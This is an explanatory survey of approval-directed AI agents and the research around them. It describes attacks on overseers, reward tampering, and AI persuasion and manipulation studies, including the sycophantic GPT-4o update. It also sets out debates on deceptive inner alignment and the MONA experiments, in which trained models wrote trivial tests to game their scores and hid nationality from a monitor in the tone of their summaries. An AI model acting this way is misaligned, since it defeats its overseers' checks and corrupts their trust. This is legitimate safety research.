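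*Concrete approval-directed agents* divides such attacks into two classes. A recoverable attack is one that the operator can still discover and respond to. If a proposal contains a misleading argument, for example, the learner that challenges proposals can rebut it. The operator then gives the proposal a low score, and training makes similar arguments less common.

An unrecoverable attack prevents this correction. A proposal might threaten the operator, or it might exploit a flaw in her computer to register her approval before she can consult anyone.

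The difference matters because people improve the protocol by running it and repairing the faults they find. They can recover from being fooled by a few bad arguments, but they cannot learn in the same way from an attack that does lasting damage the first time it succeeds.

Christiano's main safeguard was to give the operator plenty of help. By the time she reviews a new system, she and other users have dealt with many slightly weaker ones, and she can consult systems as capable as the one she is judging. He did not know how well this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

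One alternative was to have the agent imitate people instead of seeking approval. Another was to have the operator judge the agent's thinking as well as its proposals. If she could see it searching for unknown security flaws, she could disapprove of the search before it led to an attack.

### Forged ratings and simulated overseers

In the learning loop described in Christiano's 2014 essay, Arthur predicts ratings that Hugh may enter later. The essay warns that someone else might enter false ratings, which could affect Arthur as soon as it expects them to appear.

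A burglar might plan to break into the office tonight and enter a rating of 1 for "leave the door unlocked". If Arthur predicts that rating, it leaves the door unlocked, and the burglar gets in and enters it. If Arthur instead expects the door to be locked, it locks the door and no false rating appears. Either prediction comes true because Arthur acts on it, and in the first case Hugh's opinion has no influence.

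Christiano describes a more unusual attack in *Of simulations and inductive definitions* (2016). A system called A manages a user's computer by doing what the user would do, and hands 1 per cent of decisions to a human. A receives a message asking it to run a program, P, which would create N simulated copies of A in its exact current state. In these simulations, another program replaces the human and always responds to the message by running P. According to the message, there is also a small probability, ε, that a similar attack has already happened, so A may itself be one of the copies.

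A real user would discard the message. But A has to predict what *its* human would do, and that depends on whether it is in a simulation. If A runs P with probability p, the probability that the copies exist is

q = ε + p − εp

On one way of counting, there are then qN expected copies of A for every original. A would conclude that it is probably a copy, and would run P with probability

p = qN / (qN + 1)

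Suppose ε is 0.001 and N is one million. Then q is at least 0.001, so p is at least 1,000/1,001. A is almost certain to run the program, even though the attacker may have done nothing except send a message.

A system could avoid this by ignoring the possibility that it is in a simulation, as most people would. Christiano considered training many copies of the system and deleting most of them, so that it would learn to expect to be on the one "real" computer. But an attacker could simulate the whole training process, including that computer.

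He also suggested a watchdog that alerts a person if it estimates more than a one-in-a-million chance that they would judge an action a critical failure. The watchdog could raise the alarm even if it assigned a very high probability to being in a simulation, as long as it gave a little weight to the alternative. He thought the most promising solution was to build systems that think about a task as their user does, because the user doesn't consider whether she is in a simulation.

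Christiano concluded that the attack was probably not a deal-breaker. He expected it to affect fairly weak systems too, which would give researchers evidence long before it could cause a catastrophe.

### Weak points in human judgment

Hugh's judgment can also change without an attack. Thinking for a long time might make him care less about the real world, so Christiano wanted the hypothetical Hugh to spend his few hours thinking at his desk under completely normal conditions. More powerful and unusual overseers could come later, in small steps, with AI assistants helping to check each change.

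Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, has argued that even an ordinary person at a desk may not be safe. He starts from adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make a model fail. For example, researchers have made an image classifier identify a panda as a gibbon by adding faint noise to the picture.

Dai argues that people probably have adversarial inputs too. Human judgment developed in a limited range of situations, and a capable AI could present arguments or choices far outside that range. A perfect model of Hugh would reproduce these weaknesses, so Arthur would need to do more than predict Hugh correctly.

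Training can produce an attack on the overseer that nobody planned. Suppose a line of thought about crop rotation happens to end in a sentence that confuses Hugh, the overseer, into giving a top rating. Training then makes that line of thought more common. An overseer who is smarter than the agent and can see some of its thinking might notice it planning an attack, but here Hugh would find only thoughts about crops.

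### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler case, in which an agent's action corrupts the mechanism that scores it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives its score after it acts, so an action that interferes with the scoring never gets an accurate score. A supervisor could score each action before the agent takes it, but she would have to keep up with the agent. Decoupled approval has a similar effect because the agent takes one action and asks for a score on another.

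The agent's policy, π, gives a probability to every action available in the current state, s. The agent draws two actions from it independently. It carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. Her true approval of k is δ(s, k), but the agent receives

d = δ(s, k) + c

Here c is the corruption in the state that results from a. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters, θ:

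θ_new = θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. A high score therefore reinforces k, the action the agent asked about, rather than a, the action that may have caused the corruption.

For example, an agent can either work, which its supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which she rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the agent's next score. It currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press the button.

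With decoupling, the button adds 10 to half the scores, whichever action the agent asked about. The average score is 1 + 5 = 6 when the agent asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about pressing the button, so the agent learns to work.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the corruption adds E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the expected update. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of the actions add up to one, so the corruption doesn't change the expected update, whether or not the supervisor recognizes the tampering.

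Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the scoring mechanism is a physical object. The distance between two blocks represents the score, so an agent can change its score by moving a block. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards and did not explicitly penalize tampering.

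The team counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10. They tried two common training methods: Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and policy gradients, which use the update above.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
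| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone accounted for much of the improvement. Agents with approval but no decoupling considered only the immediate approval of each action, so they did not go looking for the blocks, but they tampered if they came across one on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients the rate fell to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

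The penalty failed even though the detector it relied on had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

The proof assumes that the corruption is the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for actions they call "self-aggrandizing", which raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions. They suspect that the method could still work if an agent rarely chose such actions, but they leave proving this to future work.

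Manipulating a person would often break this assumption. If Arthur persuades Hugh that flattery is harmless, Hugh's rating of flattery rises, but his other ratings may not. A proposal that sways Hugh as he reads it also breaks the assumption, because the corruption depends on the question. The experiment tested neither case because its supervisor was a fixed network that the agent could not persuade. A human supervisor would also have to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took.

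### How easily AI systems sway people

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A designer who looked at a small sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

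A milder problem occurred in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

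*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

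They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

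In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity added about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading may do little to protect an approval-directed design, because Hugh would enter his rating while he was still persuaded.

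Hugh should be harder to sway than the participants, who were online survey volunteers with no assistants to check the claims. The AI systems were also told to persuade, whereas Arthur would have to learn persuasion from its ratings. Limiting the length and speed of Arthur's explanations might help, but it would also limit how much Hugh could learn about a complicated plan. Under such limits, the AI in the experiment was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

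### Pride as a form of approval-direction

In a March 2026 post, Byrnes looks for evidence that the defence can work in a capable mind. He finds it in Alex, whose mental image of his friend deters him from deceiving that friend. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, his name for a proposed innate reward in the human brain. Alex gets a small burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself as honest, because someone he admires values honesty.

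The imagined judge doesn't have to be watching or even exist. Byrnes notes that a physicist could take pride in acting in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate the physics. He also thinks some people act on such pride when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This pride therefore differs from planning to win approval later. He acknowledges that other motives can outweigh it, so Alex might still deceive his friend.

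One commenter on *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* suggested that people who do good may do so partly because their intelligence is limited. A designer could limit an AI in the same way, but someone else could copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes had already argued that AI systems need not have the same mix of motives as the human population. He also said he was not interested in what people mainly do, because if a few people sometimes act from pride in this way, brains can do it, and he can try to work out how.

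Another reader questioned whether Alex is honest because of an imagined judge. The friend would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick, so Alex's feelings may be a proxy for the practical benefits of long-term cooperation. If so, the example is less informative about an AI that has little to lose from being found out.

The same reader suspected that people seek the approval of the whole group they identify with, not just one admired person. An AI that worked mainly with copies of itself might come to seek their approval, and its values could then drift along with theirs. If it considered a plan to deceive Hugh, it might imagine the other copies' reaction instead of his.

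## Whether goal-seeking returns inside the agent

The defences against manipulation work only if Arthur chooses each action because Hugh would rate it highly. Arthur has to predict those ratings, and predicting them well takes a lot of reasoning. In his 2014 essay, Christiano pointed out that some of this reasoning might itself be goal-directed. If Arthur performs a calculation because it expects the result to improve its predictions, it is pursuing a goal internally, even though its outward choices follow Hugh's approval.

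Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as predicting well, would give an agent a reason to acquire more computers if the agent pursued it without limit. Such an agent might also prefer that Hugh never change his mind. Christiano thought that "probably the most important follow-up question" was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without such internal goals. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

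### Two ways for goals to come back

Rice distinguishes two kinds of scepticism in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One is the belief that approval is just another thing to maximize. On this view, Arthur still looks for the action with the highest score, so it might try to trick Hugh into giving a high one.

Some critics worry about imitators, and other people have the same worry about the predictor, because a program that predicts Hugh well must represent his planning somehow. To predict that Hugh will reject a flight landing at noon, for example, Arthur has to work out that Hugh wants to be at a meeting at eleven. Rice quotes the claim that such a predictor must use "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally", where a consequentialist is anything that chooses actions for their results. If Arthur simulated planners in enough detail, they might pursue their own aims and eventually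 overpower the approval-seeking layer around them.

An agent can represent a plan without wanting it to succeed, just as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting the burglary to succeed. The worry about the predictor is therefore serious only if Arthur's model of a planner can affect the world in pursuit of its own goals, and the quoted claim does not show how likely that is.

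Whether "maximize the rating" is one more goal depends on what counts as a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* says that the line is unclear, but that one useful test is whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict what it does in new situations. An Arthur whose goal was high ratings would pull a lever that made Hugh rate everything at 1, but an Arthur that followed Christiano's rule would leave the lever alone because today's Hugh would object.

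This objection therefore doesn't refute Christiano's rule as a definition. But in an office without a lever, the two versions of Arthur might behave identically, and a designer who had only watched Arthur work there could not tell which version they had built.

### Approval at every step

Christiano responded to the problem of internal goals by applying the rule inside Arthur as well. Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, rather than because it will improve a prediction. This is internal approval-direction, and it differs from maximizing Hugh's approval of the final action.

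The difference matters when Hugh makes mistakes. Suppose one proposal in a million contains wording that confuses him into giving it a top rating. An Arthur that maximizes approval has a reason to search for that wording. An internally approval-directed Arthur would first have to take the step "look for wording that confuses Hugh", which Hugh would reject. Christiano writes in *Approval directed agents* that such an action may earn reported approval, but not "for approved reasons".

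This protects Hugh against a deliberate search for his weaknesses. It helps less if Arthur comes across the confusing wording through steps that all look innocent, as in the earlier example of thoughts about crop rotation.

Christiano also made the argument conditional on Hugh being coherent. If each step Arthur takes is the one that best serves some quantity X, its overall behaviour serves X. Christiano expected approved steps to add up to approved behaviour in the same way. But suppose a report normally goes through ten checks, and Hugh would drop any one of them to save time. If he rates each removal without considering how many checks are left, Arthur removes all ten, which Hugh would never have approved as a single decision.

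Rice records the reply that an approval-directed agent searches over individual actions, so it produces a harmful sequence only if every action in it earns high approval. How well this guards against harm seems to depend on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes wrote as if "help me stay in control" were a single action, in which case Hugh judges the whole purpose of what Arthur is doing. If each action is a single keystroke, Hugh could approve every one without seeing its purpose, unless he also considers the plan behind it.

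### The regress down to machine instructions

If every step needs Hugh's approval, so does working out whether he would approve. A computer works this out by moving data between registers, which hold the numbers it is currently using. To decide whether Hugh would approve of moving that data, it would have to move more data, and so on without end.

Christiano accepted that approval-direction stops making sense at the level of individual instructions, where the program moves data from register A to register B because that is the next instruction. But he argued that the same is true of goal-directed agents. A chess program copies a number because it was programmed to, without evaluating whether doing so will help it win. The programmer chose that instruction because she thought it would help.

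Heuristics, or rules of thumb, fall between single instructions and considered decisions. A goal-directed agent follows heuristics selected or learned because they tend to serve its goal, while an approval-directed agent follows heuristics that tend to lead to approved actions. These will often be the same heuristics, because people frequently decide what they want a piece of code to do next by asking what end result they want. In such cases, Christiano wrote, the difference is in how designers think about the whole system and which of its properties they try to preserve.

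The reply answers the charge that internal approval-direction is incoherent, because the same regress would rule out goal-directed agents, which plainly exist. It gives much less assurance about safety. If Arthur follows most of its heuristics without considering Hugh, its behaviour depends on whatever selected those heuristics. The programmer in Christiano's account could at least choose each rule with Hugh in mind.

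Christiano considered what would happen without such a programmer. Engineers might search through a huge number of possible agents, treating each as a black box and keeping those whose behaviour showed signs of intelligence. He thought this could eventually find an agent as intelligent as a person, but that it would be difficult to select for approval-direction this way. The engineers would have very little data on approval and no control over the agent's internal workings, which the search would probably have optimized for whatever measure of "approval-directedness" they used. An agent that maximized Hugh's reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making them reliably pursue it.

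He noted that anyone trying to build an agent with agreeable goals would also face the shortage of data and the gap between tests and later behaviour. In 2014 he thought such a search was unlikely but possible, and he expected engineers to use similar methods mainly for components, such as a network that recognizes objects for a navigation system. The training of today's large language models looks more like the search he worried about. Engineers choose the training data and the reward, and training sets billions of internal numbers that nobody chose individually.

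### When the ratings carry a goal with them

Even if training worked perfectly, Hugh's ratings might teach Arthur the kind of behaviour approval-direction was supposed to avoid. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2020 when he criticized myopic optimization, which trains each action only on its immediate reward. Myopic optimization is part of MONA, a method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed with Filan in 2025.

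Ngo began with a mathematical equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an overseer gives action a in state s. For any such M, there is a reward function that leads an ordinary, far-sighted learner to make the same choices:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and γ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count.

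Suppose γ is 0.9. Hugh would rate drafting a report at 0.8, and it leads to a state where the best action has a rating of 0.9. The converted reward for drafting is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01. He would rate putting it off at 0.3, and it leads to a state where the best action has a rating of 0.5, so the reward is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.15. A far-sighted learner adds the discounted value of what comes next, which brings the totals back to 0.8 and 0.3. It drafts the report, as an approval-trained learner would. (These figures are only illustrative.)

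The equivalence has two limits. It assumes that the agent can't tamper with its training, and the converted reward can depend on the action as well as the outcome, so it need not describe a future that anyone would want. One reply to Ngo described an agent that gives each action a random score when it first considers that action, and always takes the action with the highest score. This agent also maximizes a score, but nobody would expect it to seek power. Whether maximizing approval is dangerous therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve.

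Ngo's main argument was that training an agent on approval can teach it the same behavior as rewarding it for outcomes. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has reason to acquire land, tools and influence, because these lead to more berries. Suppose a supervisor instead approves of each action according to how many berries she expects it to bring. If she predicts well, she gives high approval to acquiring these resources, and the agent learns to acquire them.

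Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that a supervisor would disapprove if she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. He also cited a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles because this earned points. A person rating its moves one at a time would not have approved of the circling. Shah agreed with Christiano that small errors in approval are much less dangerous than small errors in a reward function. Ngo replied that a supervisor who can recognize a power grab could just as easily penalize it with an ordinary reward.

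They eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can approve of actions without estimating the consequences. Shah thought they could. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they usually reach this view by predicting outcomes. Ngo thought rules like this would not be enough to train an agent to find new strategies, because the overseer would not know the value of an unfamiliar action until she had worked out its consequences. Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation by making the overseer more capable than the agent.

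Alex Turner, who also works on alignment, compared two machines meant to give him a fun day. The first, rewarded according to an imperfect definition of fun, might take over the world to secure its reward. The second would take the actions he expected to lead to a fun day, so it would need his approval at every stage, and he thought it hard for so many separate judgments to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo objected that the judgments are not separate, because they all depend on the same forecast of a fun day.

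Ngo's argument seems right about a supervisor who rates actions purely by their expected results. It is weaker if the supervisor also rejects some kinds of action regardless of their results, as Hugh might reject any attempt to mislead him. But each such rule may reduce performance somewhat, and the supervisor can apply it only to actions he or she recognizes as breaking it.

Ngo also thought that rating actions immediately might not prevent manipulation. In his example, a model writes a bestselling novel, and a supervisor rates each paragraph before seeing the next. The model plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail, she in effect reads the propaganda. The propaganda influences her to rate the opening slightly higher, which rewards the plan to manipulate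 her.

A supervisor who makes vaguer predictions would be safer, but she could not reward plans whose success depends on details, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it. Ngo acknowledged that her predictions might be precise enough for the rocket but too vague to reproduce the propaganda. He thought this unlikely because engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

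### An agent aimed at the verdict

Turner had earlier found approval-based methods intriguing. An approval agent does what a predictor recommends at each step, which he saw as different from following a policy that training selected to maximize a signal. Only a very particular kind of policy pursues power. Maximization reliably produces such policies, but he thought they would otherwise be extremely rare. He therefore thought a poor prediction of approval would almost certainly not turn the agent against people.

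By 2022 he had come to think that designers should not aim any agent at an evaluator's verdict, including approval-directed agents that choose from a rich set of actions. He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to value hard work, while the other wants whatever plan his mental model of his mother would rate highest. If some absurd plan would trick that model into giving an enormous rating, the second child wants to find it, but the first has no reason to.

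Turner made the same point about a machine that is supposed to produce diamonds. If its goal is to produce diamonds, it has reason to avoid errors in its estimate of how many a plan will yield, but if its goal is a high estimate, it has reason to exploit those errors. The evaluator then has to avoid being fooled by any plan the agent can devise, and Turner thought it unwise to build a system whose parts work against each other.

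He did not object to comparing plans. Someone who considers a few plans and carries out the one that feels best is using an evaluation, but getting a good evaluation is not the purpose of their search.

Shah accepted that tricking the evaluator was a real danger but asked how designers would produce the child who values hard work. They might instead get one who values difficulty, keeps signing up for harder courses, and earns worse and worse marks. Likewise, if a machine holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and its trainers reward it by mistake, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. Shah also argued that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. The evaluator could reject plans that would make the agent much more intelligent without also improving the evaluator.

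Turner answered that the two machines would have different training histories. Training that rewards high estimates would reinforce habits of thought about the estimator, so the machine might readily think of studying how the estimator works. A machine rewarded in training for finding diamonds would have had little reason to develop such habits. Shah largely agreed, but pointed out that the comparison now depended on how each machine was trained, which Turner's argument about motivation had left out.

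Turner then set out where he thought they differed:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent that seeks a good evaluation | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent with the intended values of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

Shah did not adopt this account. He said he still had no definition of the kind of agent Turner was criticizing under which approval-directed agents would count but Turner's own example, a diamond-seeking planner, would not.

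Turner's critique applies most directly to an Arthur that searches a vast range of plans for the highest predicted rating. Internal approval-direction is supposed to prevent that search, since Hugh would disapprove of Arthur looking for Hugh's errors. But it is unclear what procedure Arthur would follow instead. One comment in Rice's collection objects that unless someone specifies the mathematics that replaces taking the highest-scoring action, the agent may do something very similar, with the same problems.

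### What training on approval might produce

Training can also leave Arthur with an aim that has nothing to do with approval. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, evaluates each proposal for outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that was trying to achieve its training objective, and inner alignment is whether training would produce a model that was trying to achieve it.

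Suppose that Arthur has always earned high ratings by finishing Hugh's paperwork accurately. Several different aims would explain this record, and they would lead to different behaviour if Arthur found that it could secretly enter its own ratings:

| What Arthur learned to pursue | Behaviour in training | Behaviour when it can enter its own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that Hugh would approve of now | Accurate paperwork | Leaves the ratings alone |
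| High numbers in the ratings file | Accurate paperwork | Enters a 1 |
| Finished paperwork | Accurate paperwork | Enters a 1 if this gets more paperwork done |
| An unrelated aim, with approval as cover | Accurate paperwork | Enters a 1 if this helps and nobody will notice |

Only the Arthur in the top row is approval-directed, and more examples of accurate paperwork would not distinguish it from the others. The last row is what Hubinger calls deception, because that Arthur behaves well in training only to serve an aim its trainers would reject.

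One proposal Hubinger considers, approval-based amplification, trains a model to win the approval of a person who has the model's help. He doubts that anyone could easily guarantee its outer alignment, because the model might game the approval signal, for instance by offering an idea that seems compelling but proves useless when someone tries it. People will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, the model may look much better than it is.

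For inner alignment, Hubinger proposes checking for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify. He suggests myopic thinking, in which the model chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the consequences of producing it. A single rating of a single action is compatible with myopic thinking, and he notes that such checks could be used to produce approval-directed agents.

If overseers inspect the model only after a stretch of training, it may already have become deceptive and started to hide it. Penalizing signs of deception throughout training might prevent this, but it might also teach the model to pass inspection by making its thoughts harder to read. Hubinger thinks that problem could be worse with approval than with imitation, because approval directly rewards fooling the person who gives it. He thinks approval could also help, since it may train the model to give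 its overseer more useful information.

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, which makes these checks more important. If Hugh rates actions by their long-term effects, Arthur has to think about those effects to predict the ratings. Training rewards Arthur whether he thinks about the effects only to predict Hugh or wants to bring them about. Hubinger replied to Ngo that he cared much more about how a model thinks than about how it is trained, and that far-sighted training might conceivably produce a myopic thinker. As Ngo pointed out, though, nobody had specified myopic thinking very well, which makes it hard to verify.

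### What each side thought would settle the matter

In a comment on Arbital, a defender of act-based agents described a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the instruction as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The user cares about avoiding huge side effects as well as painting the cars. The defender wanted to turn almost all such problems into ordinary learning problems, in which people reject plans with huge side effects and the agent learns to avoid them. The other side of the debate did not expect this to be easy to learn.

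Rice quotes a critic who suspected that saying "the AI will just predict that by modeling humans" only moved the unsolved problems into the part that does the modelling. On this view, even if the predictor had a good record of predicting Hugh, someone would still have to explain what goes on inside it and why it has no aims of its own.

Christiano proposed studying the question in various concrete scenarios because he expected the answer to depend on how people built AI. An agent assembled from parts that its designers understood might be approval-directed throughout. For an agent shaped as a whole by training, one informative test would be to offer it a harmful plan, unlike anything in its training, that would earn a high recorded rating even though Hugh would reject it. If the agent turned the plan down, that would be some evidence that it had learned to care about Hugh's judgment, provided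 it did not know it was being tested.

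## Experiments that train agents on approval instead of outcomes

In the late 2000s, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and rates its behaviour. The agent learns to predict the ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It is greedy, meaning that it does not add up future ratings, and it relies on the person to consider an action's later effects when rating it.

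MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) uses a similar idea to prevent reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in January 2025. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar aim, which they wanted to make precise and test. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that developers can in some cases prevent bad behaviour that they know will happen, even if they can't tell when.

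### What MONA changes in training

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. MONA counts only the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's opinion of the action's expected consequences.

| Training method | In state s₀, the agent takes the action a that maximizes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s₀, a) + E[ γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + … ] |
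| MONA | rᴵ(s₀, a) + rᴬ(s₀, a) |

Here s₁ and s₂ are later states, a₁ and a₂ are the actions the agent takes in them, and γ is again the discount factor. The immediate reward is rᴵ. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose Arthur first drafts a checklist for a report and then writes the report, which Hugh marks against the checklist. Hugh would rate an easy checklist at 0.6 and a thorough one at 0.8. The report would later earn 1.0 with the easy checklist and 0.7 with the thorough one. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favours the easy checklist, by 1.6 to 1.5. MONA favours the thorough one, by 0.8 to 0.6, because the mark for the report has no influence on how Arthur drafts the checklist. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

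Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives this creates, using a diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that counts for that action. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every state brings a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, only the present reward and the present approval count. Arthur can still gain by making Hugh think well of today's action, even by misleading him, but gains nothing by arranging for high ratings next week.

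The theorem covers what training rewards, so it does not guarantee how the trained agent will behave. An agent that picked up its own goal in some other way could still carry out a long plan. An agent could also take the first step of a reward hack because that step happened to look good, and then find the rest easy to complete.

Even the natural assumption that agents earn more reward when they look further ahead can fail by chance. Suppose one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and gets −91. Lindner told Filan that the team never found assumptions it was happy with that would give stronger guarantees.

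The results about performance are more encouraging. If the approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it takes the action that would be best if the expert then took over. The agent is perfect if the expert is, and otherwise it can outperform the expert, which an imitator cannot do.

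### A programmer that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, an agent partly controlled how its own work was judged. It received a programming problem in ordinary language and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then a program to solve the problem. A language model scored the tests for correctness and validity but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was mainly the share of those tests it passed.

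An agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Ordinary training gave it an especially strong incentive to do so because the test score counted only a tenth as much as the program score.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small Google language model, on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds. The model could already solve most of these problems, so they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve it. They believe these instructions subtly affected what it learned.

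Both agents became better programmers over the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on good tests that neither agent had written.

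Both agents received the same scores from the same judge. They differed only in whether training used the program's score to reinforce the choice of tests. The MONA agent also tried easy tests, but training did not reinforce them.

Filan asked Lindner why MONA would discourage easy tests, since they can be just as correct as hard ones. Lindner replied that if the judge scored only correctness, MONA would not push the agent towards or away from easy tests, and the result would depend on what the model already tended to write. He thought the judge probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, even though nobody had asked for it. He considered this a reasonable model of a person who finds ten identical tests odd but doesn't recognize a trick.

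The team did not try a judge that scored only correctness, so MONA's success here seems to depend on an overseer who rates preparing a hack a little below honest work, or on an agent with no particular tendency to prepare one.

Agents sometimes also cheated by writing a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA is not designed to prevent this hack, because it takes only one step. A penalty on long programs discouraged it, but may also have increased the incentive for easy tests, which short, trivial programs can pass. The penalty was typically between 0.2 and 1 point, while passing every test earned only 1 point.

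### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

In the second experiment, an agent could earn more reward by hiding forbidden information from a monitor. The agent read an invented loan application and wrote a summary. The monitor, a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

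In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant earned more than they spent predicted the correct decision in only 70 per cent of cases, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

Farquhar and colleagues again trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, with five seeds for each method. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above this, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalized it. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

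The ordinary agent seems to have hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote positively about her very low debt-to-income ratio when she was described as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was described as English. Farquhar and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration that a standard reinforcement learning set-up can teach a language model to hide information in ordinary text.

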